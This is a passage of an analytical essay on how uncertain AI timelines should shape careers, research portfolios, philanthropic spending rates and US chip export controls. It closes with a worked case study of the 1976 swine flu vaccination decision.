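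That is a smaller discount than most people would guess, though someone who sees a 50% chance of AI within five years would have to halve their estimate of the book's value. To decide whether writing the book is the best use of her time, the author also has to compare it with what she could do instead, and Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety has an advantage now because so few people are doing it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

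### The reply: most people should prepare for early arrival

In the leading comment, Ryan Greenblatt accepts many of Ord's points but thinks most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines. He puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five years.

He also thinks people have more leverage if AI comes early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. It is easier to design a solution for a world much like today's than for an unknown one. The danger is greater, so there is more of it to remove. And people think more clearly about concrete events in the near future than about distant ones. (The last of these reasons is about psychology and seems the easiest to imitate, since someone working on a ten-year project can give herself concrete tasks for next month.)

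Ord's and Greenblatt's five-year probabilities, 20% and 50%, lead to opposite choices in the researcher's table. At 20%, slow building is worth more than the sprint (6.6 against 3.6), while at 50% the sprint is worth more (6 against 4.5). The probabilities are for different milestones, since AI could automate its own development some time before it transforms the world, but the difference between them is large enough to explain much of the disagreement.

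Greenblatt also makes an argument that depends less on the date. He expects work aimed at early arrival to be quite useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if it comes early. If he is right and the sprint is worth 5 instead of 2 when AI is late, the break-even probability drops from 40% to 25%, not far above Ord's 20%. But a sprint can also do harm. A company might bring the danger forward by building ever more powerful AI on the grounds that someone else soon will. If the sprint is worth −2 when AI is late, the break-even probability rises to 53%, slightly above even Greenblatt's forecast. How useful the sprint is when AI is late therefore matters about as much as the forecast, but people debate it much less.

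A similar defence of sprinting, that work for a late arrival can wait, holds for only some of that work. Training students or supporting a junior politician who might hold high office in 2040 takes many years whenever one starts. Greenblatt himself has said elsewhere that recruiting and community building, which are among the slowest kinds of this work, deserve more money.

### What success would be worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

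Greenblatt and Ord mostly discuss how much people can reduce the danger. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor pointed out that leverage also depends on how good the future would be if those efforts succeeded. Their rough research note for Forethought, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

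The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, describes what each world might look like. If full automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it, in a world similar to the present one. AI safety donors will be rich but won't have time to spend most of their money. By 2035 a Chinese project might be ahead, though an American one is still more likely to be, and institutions will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor also expect slower progress after automation in the later scenarios, which would give people more time to react.

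They divide the good that people can do into two parts. One comes from making it less likely that AI takes over from humanity. The other comes from improving the future that follows if it doesn't. In words, the total is

(cut in takeover risk) × (value of a future without takeover) + (chance of no takeover) × (increase in that value)

with the chance of no takeover measured after the effort to reduce the risk. A researcher who can cut the risk by the same amount in two scenarios has more leverage in the one with the better future. Someone who works on preventing coups, say, has more leverage where humanity is more likely to survive to benefit.

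MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover by giving probabilities for four things that have to go right. Each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met. Multiplying the four gives the value, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. Each cell shows Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
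|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls the world | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value reported in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

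Taylor estimates that the future is 29% better if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%, which they round to 30–50%. Compared with arrival in 2045, Taylor estimates that 2035 is 93% better and MacAskill 58%, or roughly 55–90%. The 2027 scenario scores worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power during very rapid progress, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to be in charge.

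One of these figures seems to be miscalculated. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would make the 2035 future 75% better instead of 93%.

The corrected estimate is still imprecise, because every probability in the table is a judgement. The first row has some visible reasoning behind it. Taylor, for instance, thinks there is an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive lead in the 2027 scenario and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. But she describes her numbers in the other rows as "illegible guesses". MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, but this hardly affects the comparison because he is pessimistic about all three dates. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. They consider the idea of counting the value of success more important than the numbers,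 which seems right.

If the 30–50% figure is right, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. This assumes the two scenarios are equally likely. If she thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, she would need to cut it by 2.6 to 3 points in the 2027 scenario.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well clear the first of these hurdles. If AI comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and these researchers and policymakers already know the companies that matter. Funders, by contrast, could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. With more time, they could spend much more, especially if there is a long period in which they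 can pay for human-level AI to do safety research. MacAskill and Taylor therefore recommend that funders trying to prevent takeover aim closer to 2035. For work on improving the future after that danger has passed, they tentatively favour still later dates, such as 2045.

In December 2026 the earliest scenario is only a year away. Someone who is already useful therefore has more reason to work on it now, if it still looks likely, while a beginner who needs a year of training has less. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organisation, urged readers on 30 November to spend 2027 working on AI safety. In October it had told staff at AI companies to check whether events had overtaken their projects and, if so, to move immediately. This advice is sensible for company staff, who already have the skills, but a first-year university student should be slower to follow it.

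### One career and a whole community

The researcher's best plan was either all sprint or all slow building because, in her table, twice the effort does twice the good. This is clearly false for a community of thousands, because the first hundred people to work on a problem take the best opportunities and the next hundred achieve less.

Suppose instead that results grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort does only twice as much. If everyone sprints, the community gets 10 when AI comes early. If everyone builds slowly, it gets 8 when AI comes late. To keep the algebra simple, neither kind of work has any value in the other scenario. With a 40% chance of early arrival and a share x of effort on the sprint, the expected total is

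0.4 × 10 × √x + 0.6 × 8 × √(1 − x) = 4√x + 4.8√(1 − x)

The best split is where moving one more person between the two would make no difference. There,

x / (1 − x) = (4 / 4.8)² ≈ 0.69

and x is about 41%. The total is then 6.25, compared with 4.8 if everyone builds slowly and 4 if everyone sprints. An equal split gives 6.22, which is almost as good, although a half-and-half plan could never be the best for the individual researcher.

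The community also doesn't need an accurate forecast. If the true chance of early arrival were 20% or 60% and the community still kept 41% of its people on the sprint, it would lose less than 8% of what it could have achieved. The single researcher can lose a much larger share. If the chance is 60% and she builds slowly, she gets 3.8 when she could have had 6.8.

This partly answers the objection that titotal's advice to look for robust plans fails when there is no good middle path. One person often has no such path. The 5.5 and 5 she gets by splitting her time are probably too generous, since half a doctorate is worth much less than half as much as a whole one. A community or a large funder can have a good middle path even if each of its members follows an extreme one. But this depends on how fast returns diminish. If results grew with effort to the power of 0.9, which is nearly proportional,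 the sprint's best share would be only 14%, and the forecast would matter a great deal again.

The best career choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. With these made-up payoffs, if 70% of the community were already working on early arrival, one more person joining them would do more good than one more person working on late arrival only if the chance of early arrival was above 55%. Greenblatt, who puts that chance at 50%, would then be wrong to recommend early-arrival work to most newcomers. If only 20% were working on early arrival, Ord might be wrong to worry about betting. Neither of them says how many people work on each, and a count might do more to settle their disagreement than another forecast would.

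Research organisations can divide their own effort in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that AI developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place quickly if very capable AI arrived before 2030. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the idea to a research programme. In the short term, researchers would fine-tune an existing model to act as a guardrail on other AI systems, while also working towards a new kind of AI with much stronger safety guarantees. If powerful AI came early, they would at least have the guardrail.

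But some useful preparations can't be made quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investing in work that helps in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. It also warns that many of its proposals may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders predict. A portfolio of these proposals would be less balanced than it looks, because nearly all of its benefits would come late.

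### When to spend a fund

A donor has to choose how much to give each year as well as what to support. Suppose she wants to give equal amounts every year until transformative AI arrives. If she knew it was four years away, she would give 25% of her fund each year, and if she knew it was 20 years away, she would give 5%. With a 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the second, she can divide the fund in those proportions and give

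0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5% = 13%

of the original fund each year for four years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, she still has 48% left and gives 3% a year for the next 16.

This simple schedule ignores investment returns, other donors and the time that research takes. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more complete model and tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the model's best schedule did just 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest.

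*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an older model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. It also states that the model isn't correct. Since 5% is the maximum in this model and the minimum in another, a donor needs to decide which assumptions she believes before taking a spending rate from either.

Two models from October 2026 deal with the timing of safety work inside AI companies, where computing power is scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety can afford a constant share of at most about 15% of its total, which lowers the chance to 58%. Starting with a larger share and reducing it later helps much more. Early safety work comes before almost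 all the danger, and it costs little because the company has less computing power and worse products to withhold from customers.

But early work isn't always better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should pause to do safety research. Waiting makes the research more productive, because stronger AI models can help with it, and leaves less time for the results to go out of date. But it also leaves the world unprotected from dangers that come before the pause. Both models help explain why timing matters, but they can't be used to work out how much a donor should give this year.

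MacAskill has made a similar case for waiting to spend money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that a donor who invests with AI in mind could multiply her money 10 to 100 times. She would then do most of her giving during the intelligence explosion instead of before it. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) adds that she could spend the money on AI workers, who might help with problems beyond preventing a takeover.

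According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the charitable funder Manifund, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away only 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30 to 50%. Just over three years remained when Manifund replied in August, so MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is about 9 to 15%, which is well within Cook and Corlouer's range.

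Manifund's main argument is that giving will grow faster than investments in AI will, because the future big donors already own AI shares. When they start giving, an additional dollar will do less good. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Contra MacAskill*, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the donor spends her fortune, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of money available, and that in both cases the best opportunities will be gone.

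Suppose investing multiplies a dollar by ten, but there is a 50% chance that money will no longer be useful by the time the donor spends it. Saving then beats giving now unless a dollar spent later does less than a fifth as much good as a dollar spent today. If the good done grows with the square root of total funding, giving now wins once funding has grown more than 25-fold. If it grows with the logarithm of funding, so that each doubling adds the same amount of good, giving now wins after more than fivefold growth. With a hundredfold return, the thresholds rise to 2,500-fold and 50-fold, and Manifund's argument looks much weaker. But relying on such a return means making a large bet on short timelines.

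### What large funders say they are doing

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. That would be roughly sixfold growth in two years, which is enough to favour giving now in the logarithmic version of the example above but far from enough in the square-root version.

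Coefficient Giving describes something close to Ord's hedge. One team works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams spread their work across different timelines. Its head thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives much later. She also argues that organisations gain more from money today than from money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This counts against waiting until the intelligence explosion to spend, unless AI workers can replace the people and organisations that earlier funding would have supported.

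Some of the grants are approved very quickly. A $10 million grant for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Even so, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, which fits MacAskill and Taylor's view that money is hard to spend well at short notice. Their claim was about tens of billions of dollars, though, and spending a billion a year has turned out to be possible.

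Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, but it kept growing faster than they could give it away. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had roughly $21 billion left, which puts their giving to all causes at about 3% a year. A billion dollars for AI safety would be nearly 5% of the $21 billion, close to Cook and Corlouer's minimum, although other donors may provide part of it.

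Much of the money that funders expect next depends on AI companies doing well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a possible $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, writes that Anthropic has since listed its shares, and asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and mentioned Claude's estimate of 10%.

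A crash like that would probably come with slower progress and a later arrival. Another of Chen's commenters suggests that losing the money might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in such a world. MacAskill and Taylor's note implies the opposite for work on preventing takeover, because a later arrival gives funders time to use large sums well. A donor who follows the note and aims for 2035, but keeps everything in AI shares for the high returns, could have ten times her money if AI comes in 2028 and a fifth of it if AI comes in 2035. Selling some of the shares would leave her with more money if AI comes in 2035 and less if it comes in 2028, when she may not have time to spend it all anyway.

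## US chip export controls: a policy that may help if AI comes soon and backfire if it comes late

Most of the plans in the last section do at least some good even if the predicted date is wrong. But a policy can help if transformative AI comes early and do harm if it comes late, and American export controls on AI chips may be an example. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs many of these chips. The restrictions leave China with less computing power now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and that industry gains customers who can no longer buy these chips from Nvidia.

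In his essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord wrote that the controls may well have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He added that the White House had considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

### How the effect can change sign

Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that without the controls, China would add 100 units of computing power every year, importing 80 and making 20 itself. The controls block 60 of the imported units, and the other 20 still arrive through permitted sales and smuggling. In response, China's own output grows by 15% a year instead of staying at 20.

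| Year | Imports blocked | Extra Chinese output | Change in China's supply | Change if the controls cause only a quarter of the extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| 2025 | 60 | 6 | −54 | −58 |
| 2027 | 60 | 15 | −45 | −56 |
| 2029 | 60 | 26 | −34 | −53 |
| 2031 | 60 | 41 | −19 | −50 |
| 2033 | 60 | 61 | +1 | −45 |
| 2035 | 60 | 87 | +27 | −38 |

In the fourth column, the controls cut China's supply by 45 if AI arrives in 2027 and raise it by 27 if AI arrives in 2035. The sign changes in 2033. (China goes on using chips from earlier years, so its total computing power would recover a year or two after its annual supply.)

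If those are the only two possible dates, and a unit of Chinese computing power matters equally at both, the break-even probability of early arrival is 27/(45 + 27), or 37.5%. But a unit may matter more at the later date. Forethought expects a late intelligence explosion to depend more on making chips quickly, which China may do better than the United States.

In the last column, China would have achieved three-quarters of the extra output without the controls. The controls still reduce its supply in 2035, so the date AI arrives affects only how much they help. Two officials who expect AI at the same time could therefore disagree about the policy because they disagree about Chinese industry.

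### From 2022 to December 2026

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, credits the first Trump administration with pioneering the idea of chip export controls. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he recalls that Trump's officials kept China from getting the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. In May 2025, the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

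In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials now review applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The government takes 25% of the price, and exports to China can't exceed half of what the manufacturer sells to American customers.

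In November 2026 the administration tightened a different part of the policy to restrict Chinese companies that had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence. Congress is considering further controls in two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

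### Did officials reason from timelines?

Ord gives no source for his statement about the White House, but people who were there or have studied the decision partly support it. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan ran an exercise on how an AI race with China might go. The exercise may have covered the arrival of human-level AI, and its results are classified. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls mainly to the National Security Council, which had concluded that AI would improve as developers got more advanced chips.

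Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at that council and had moved to Anthropic by September 2025, when he gave the interview published as ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He recalled that officials focused heavily on where language models were going in 2022. But he said it was easiest for people to understand that computers with these chips help design weapons, even if few of the chips are used that way.

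So officials expected more chips to produce much more powerful AI. None of these accounts mentions a year, or anyone comparing what the controls would do if that AI came early with what they would do if it came late. Sullivan's stated aim at the time, to keep "as large of a lead as possible", would make sense on almost any timeline. When the ChinaTalk interviewer asked Chhabra how much a small probability of radical change had influenced policy, he talked about what AI could already do in coding and hacking.

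Sullivan has been more explicit since leaving office. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakis, 2026), he and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy, and China is racing, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". This is the kind of reasoning Ord describes, but Sullivan published it more than three years after the first rules, so it is weak evidence of what he thought when he made them.

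The clearest argument for the controls based on when AI would arrive came from outside government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get the chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with such AI, and might be able to make that lead last. Chhabra made a similar case that September. He expected transformative capabilities within three years and thought that even 60 or 70% confidence in this mattered significantly for strategy. Either figure is well above the 37.5% in the example above. Both men had a commercial interest in the policy, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

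### The case for selling the chips

Nvidia objected in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money under the controls. Sullivan replies that the company was worth less than $400 billion then and is worth trillions now because demand outside China has been strong. This answers the complaint about revenue, but not the worry that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, argued in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that selling American chips in China takes revenue from companies such as Huawei and so slows their progress. He also defined the race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share". Someone with that aim could oppose strict controls even if powerful AI were two years away.

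The argument in the February 2026 Brookings commentary explicitly depends on the timeline. According to the commentary, a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was close and needed chips that only the United States had, but AI progress seemed to have stalled, so the controls would mainly cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. The premise that progress had stalled now looks doubtful, as METR's November study of Anthropic suggests, but a reader who still expects transformative AI to come late can accept the rest of the argument.

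In November 2025, *AI 2027*, the best-known short timeline, moved its dates later. Krishnan was angry at having been misled, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus went further and wrote that the country had built its whole national AI policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. But Krishnan was already defending chip sales in September, so the new forecast can't have persuaded him to defend them.

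Within a year the same forecasters had moved their dates earlier again, and Krishnan had left the White House. A government that tied its export policy to their forecast would have changed course twice in that time. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a plan is probably too finicky to work on if every small update to the forecast affects it. This seems especially true when another country responds to the policy by building factories.

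### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

The policy can backfire only if the controls caused much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking, and the officials who worked on them don't believe they did. Sullivan says China's leaders had declared for years that they would end their dependence on American chips. Chhabra thinks Beijing had good reason to do so once the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. He also says China tends to buy a product until it can make its own, then push out the American supplier. Sullivan gives the example of electric cars, where he thinks China used Tesla's presence to build up competitors that overtook it.

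If they are right, China builds the same factories with or without the controls, and the extra output in the table is zero. The policy then can't backfire in this way, but it becomes less useful each year as China loses interest in the imports that the controls block.

Sullivan and Chhabra are defending their own work, however, and China's desire for an independent chip industry isn't evidence of how quickly it would have built one without the controls. Axios reported in September 2025 that Beijing had told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, an order it would hardly have needed to give if the companies had preferred Chinese chips. Huawei would presumably have had fewer customers in an open market, so the controls probably did help it. But the order also shows that Beijing was prepared to create demand for Huawei's chips on its own. Both points fit a version somewhere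 between the table's last two columns, in which the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking but did not cause most of its growth.

Beijing's order also weakens Krishnan's argument, since American sales can take revenue from Huawei only if Beijing lets them. Brookings reports that when China approved some H200 imports, it attached conditions to protect its push for self-reliance. If Beijing admits only the chips that Huawei can't yet supply, the sales will add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry.

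### Shortages, smuggling and copying

In February 2026, Sullivan said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* that China had plenty of electricity, talent and data but lacked computing power. He told The Verge that the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had repeatedly called chips its main constraint. Sullivan added that until Trump allowed the H200 sales, China was struggling to build data centres abroad because it couldn't make enough chips of its own. Brookings, however, points to GLM-5, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips, with coding abilities similar to those of American models. GLM-5 shows that Chinese chips work, but it doesn't show that China can make them in large numbers.

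Both columns of the table predict a shortage in 2026. They differ by only 11 units in 2027 but by 65 in 2035. Today's shortage is therefore good evidence that the controls have had an effect, but poor evidence about whether they will backfire.

The controls also leak. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) quotes him describing "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its eventual customers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he thought the supply chain too complicated to track. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves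 to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule now covers such rentals.

Chinese companies can also copy American progress with fewer chips. Sullivan told PBS that they follow new American models fairly quickly by using distillation, which means training one model to imitate a stronger one. This is also a problem for Amodei's argument, because AI arriving soon favours the controls only if the lead they create is hard to copy. Sullivan and Feldman accept this, and add that chip controls would be nearly useless if China had a workable alternative to American hardware.

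### Why half the controls may be worse than all or none

If an official who doubts both timelines compromised by blocking 30 units of imports instead of 60, China would have nearly as much reason to make its own chips, since a supplier that has cut off some chips could cut off the rest. If the extra Chinese output stays as it is in the third column, the weaker controls reduce China's supply by 15 in 2027 instead of 45, and raise it by 57 in 2035 instead of 27. They start to increase China's supply in 2030 instead of 2033. The compromise therefore has a third of the early benefit and about twice the late harm. Smuggling has much the same effect, because it brings chips into China without making Beijing feel safer relying on them.

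Even if China's response shrank by half, the policy would only be a smaller bet with the same break-even probability. The worst outcome would be milder, but the controls would still do harm if AI came late.

The H200 policy looks like a compromise of this kind, since the United States sells China a good chip and withholds the best ones. Beijing can't count on the sales continuing, because American policy has changed direction several times since 2022. Sullivan admits that his 2022 exercise assumed the controls would stay in place, which he calls perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". This assumption mattered because the controls immediately gave China a reason to build factories, while much of their benefit depended on later administrations keeping them.

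Restricting chipmaking equipment should help more than weakening the chip controls, because it slows the factories that the chip controls encourage. If it cut the growth of Chinese output in the example from 15% to 10% a year, the controls would start to backfire in 2038 instead of 2033. Chhabra wants to restrict components and servicing as well. These measures give China a reason to make its own machines, so they too could eventually lose their effect.

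### What a review date can do

A review date would make officials reconsider the controls before the late harm arrives, but lifting the controls wouldn't undo their effects. Suppose the United States lifts them in 2029, in the version where they caused all the extra output. China gets back 60 units of imports and keeps the factories that make the extra 26. Its supply rises from 66 to 126, which is more than if the controls had never existed. Even in 2035, after the policy has backfired, lifting the controls would raise China's supply from 127 to 187.

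A late timeline might therefore be a poor reason to lift the controls now, even if it was a good reason not to impose them in 2022. Brookings' argument for loosening them needs further support, such as the value of the sales American companies are losing, or evidence that chip imports would lead Chinese chipmakers to invest less. China limits those imports, which suggests that the imports would have little effect on investment.

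A useful review would therefore compare the next few years with and without the controls, instead of asking whether the original decision was right. Officials would need current estimates of Chinese chip output, smuggling, and how many American chips China would buy if it could. They could commit in advance to dropping any control that no longer blocks much. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman also recommend using the most likely scenario as a base case and testing each policy against more dangerous ones. Tests of the chip controls should include a late arrival of transformative AI with a strong Chinese chip industry, and an early arrival in which American companies have only a short lead.

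## The 1976 swine flu vaccination: preparing for a pandemic that did not come

In March 1976 American health officials had two weeks to decide how to prepare for a pandemic that most of their advisers thought unlikely. They could have bought vaccine immediately and decided later whether to use it, an option that chip controls don't offer. Instead they committed to both buying the vaccine and giving it to people. By mid-December the pandemic had not come, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the vaccine had probably given a few hundred of them a paralysing nerve disorder.

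### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, found that he and three others had caught swine flu, a virus that normally infects pigs. Scientists linked this virus to the 1918 pandemic, which killed an estimated 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

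The fullest account is the official review by two Harvard professors, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). It reports that blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the man who then ran the government's infectious disease institute, puts the figure at about 200. Either number meant that the virus could pass between people. Almost nobody under 50 had any immunity to it. But doctors could identify only about a dozen recruits who had been ill, and searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread.

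CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, though Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, thought one very likely. They did not debate these figures at the meeting, and the government never heard the range from them. Neustadt and Fineberg got the figures from interviews more than a year later, but some of the advisers had also given estimates anonymously to an academic study, so the range is a reasonable guide to what they believed.

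The doubts were dropped as the advice passed up to the president. A memo by CDC's director, David Sencer, called a swine flu outbreak a "strong possibility" and listed the deaths of 1918 among its facts. Five days after the advisers met, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and kill a million Americans. Mathews had asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". He took this to mean more than zero and thought that was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that 2% or 5% had seemed too low.

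Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, argued more simply that public health suffers avoidable harm only if a pandemic comes and there is no programme. This treats an unnecessary programme as having no downside, which reduces the break-even probability to zero and would justify vaccinating the whole country at every flu scare.

President Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked who was in favour of mass vaccination, and they all raised their hands. When nobody voiced an objection, he offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to share doubts in private. Several of the scientists assumed he had already decided and had invited them for show. One later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask Congress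 for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### What the advisers' odds implied

Nobody gave Ford an estimate of how many lives the programme could be expected to save. A rough one needs only a few assumptions:

- Half of the 213 million Americans get the vaccine before the flu arrives. CDC's own specialists never expected to reach more than 150 million.
- The vaccine prevents 70% of deaths among the people who get it. Experts at the time thought it would prevent 60 to 80% of cases, and nobody had measured its effect on deaths directly.
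- Without a vaccine, the pandemic kills either 70,000 Americans, as *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* estimates for 1957, or 500,000, as in 1918.

Under these assumptions, the programme prevents 35% of deaths, or 24,500 in a pandemic like 1957's and 175,000 in one like 1918's. In his memo, Sencer put the cost at $134 million.

| Pandemic | Chance | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
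| Like 1957 | 2% | 490 | $273,000 |
| Like 1957 | 20% | 4,900 | $27,000 |
| Like 1918 | 2% | 3,500 | $38,000 |
| Like 1918 | 20% | 35,000 | $3,800 |

The last two rows make the programme look better than it should, because the advisers' 2% to 20% was for a pandemic of any kind. Few of them expected a severe one, and they thought antibiotics would keep deaths below the 1918 level. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have meant 2% to 20% as both the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be severe if it spread. In that case, the chance of another 1918 pandemic was between 0.04% and 4%.

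Even so, the programme looks like decent value in most of the table. An official who saw these numbers in March 1976 could reasonably have gone ahead with some kind of programme, though it was harder to decide how much to commit to straight away.

### Making the vaccine and injecting it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the batch for the coming winter. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that the companies would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point and been unable to restart production for several months. (Donald Millar managed the programme inside CDC.) The two-week deadline was therefore real, but it applied only to making the vaccine, which nobody could inject before the summer.

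Storing vaccine costs money but harms nobody. Injecting it costs more money and exposes millions of healthy people to side effects, some of them unknown. To compare the two steps, suppose the government would pay $500,000 to save a life. The $100 million for vaccine is then equivalent to 200 lives, and the other $34 million in Sencer's budget to 68. No one in March had an estimate of fatal side effects, but a careful official might have allowed for one death in every 500,000 injections, or 213 deaths if half the country were vaccinated. Including the $34 million, injecting half the country is therefore equivalent to losing about 280 lives.

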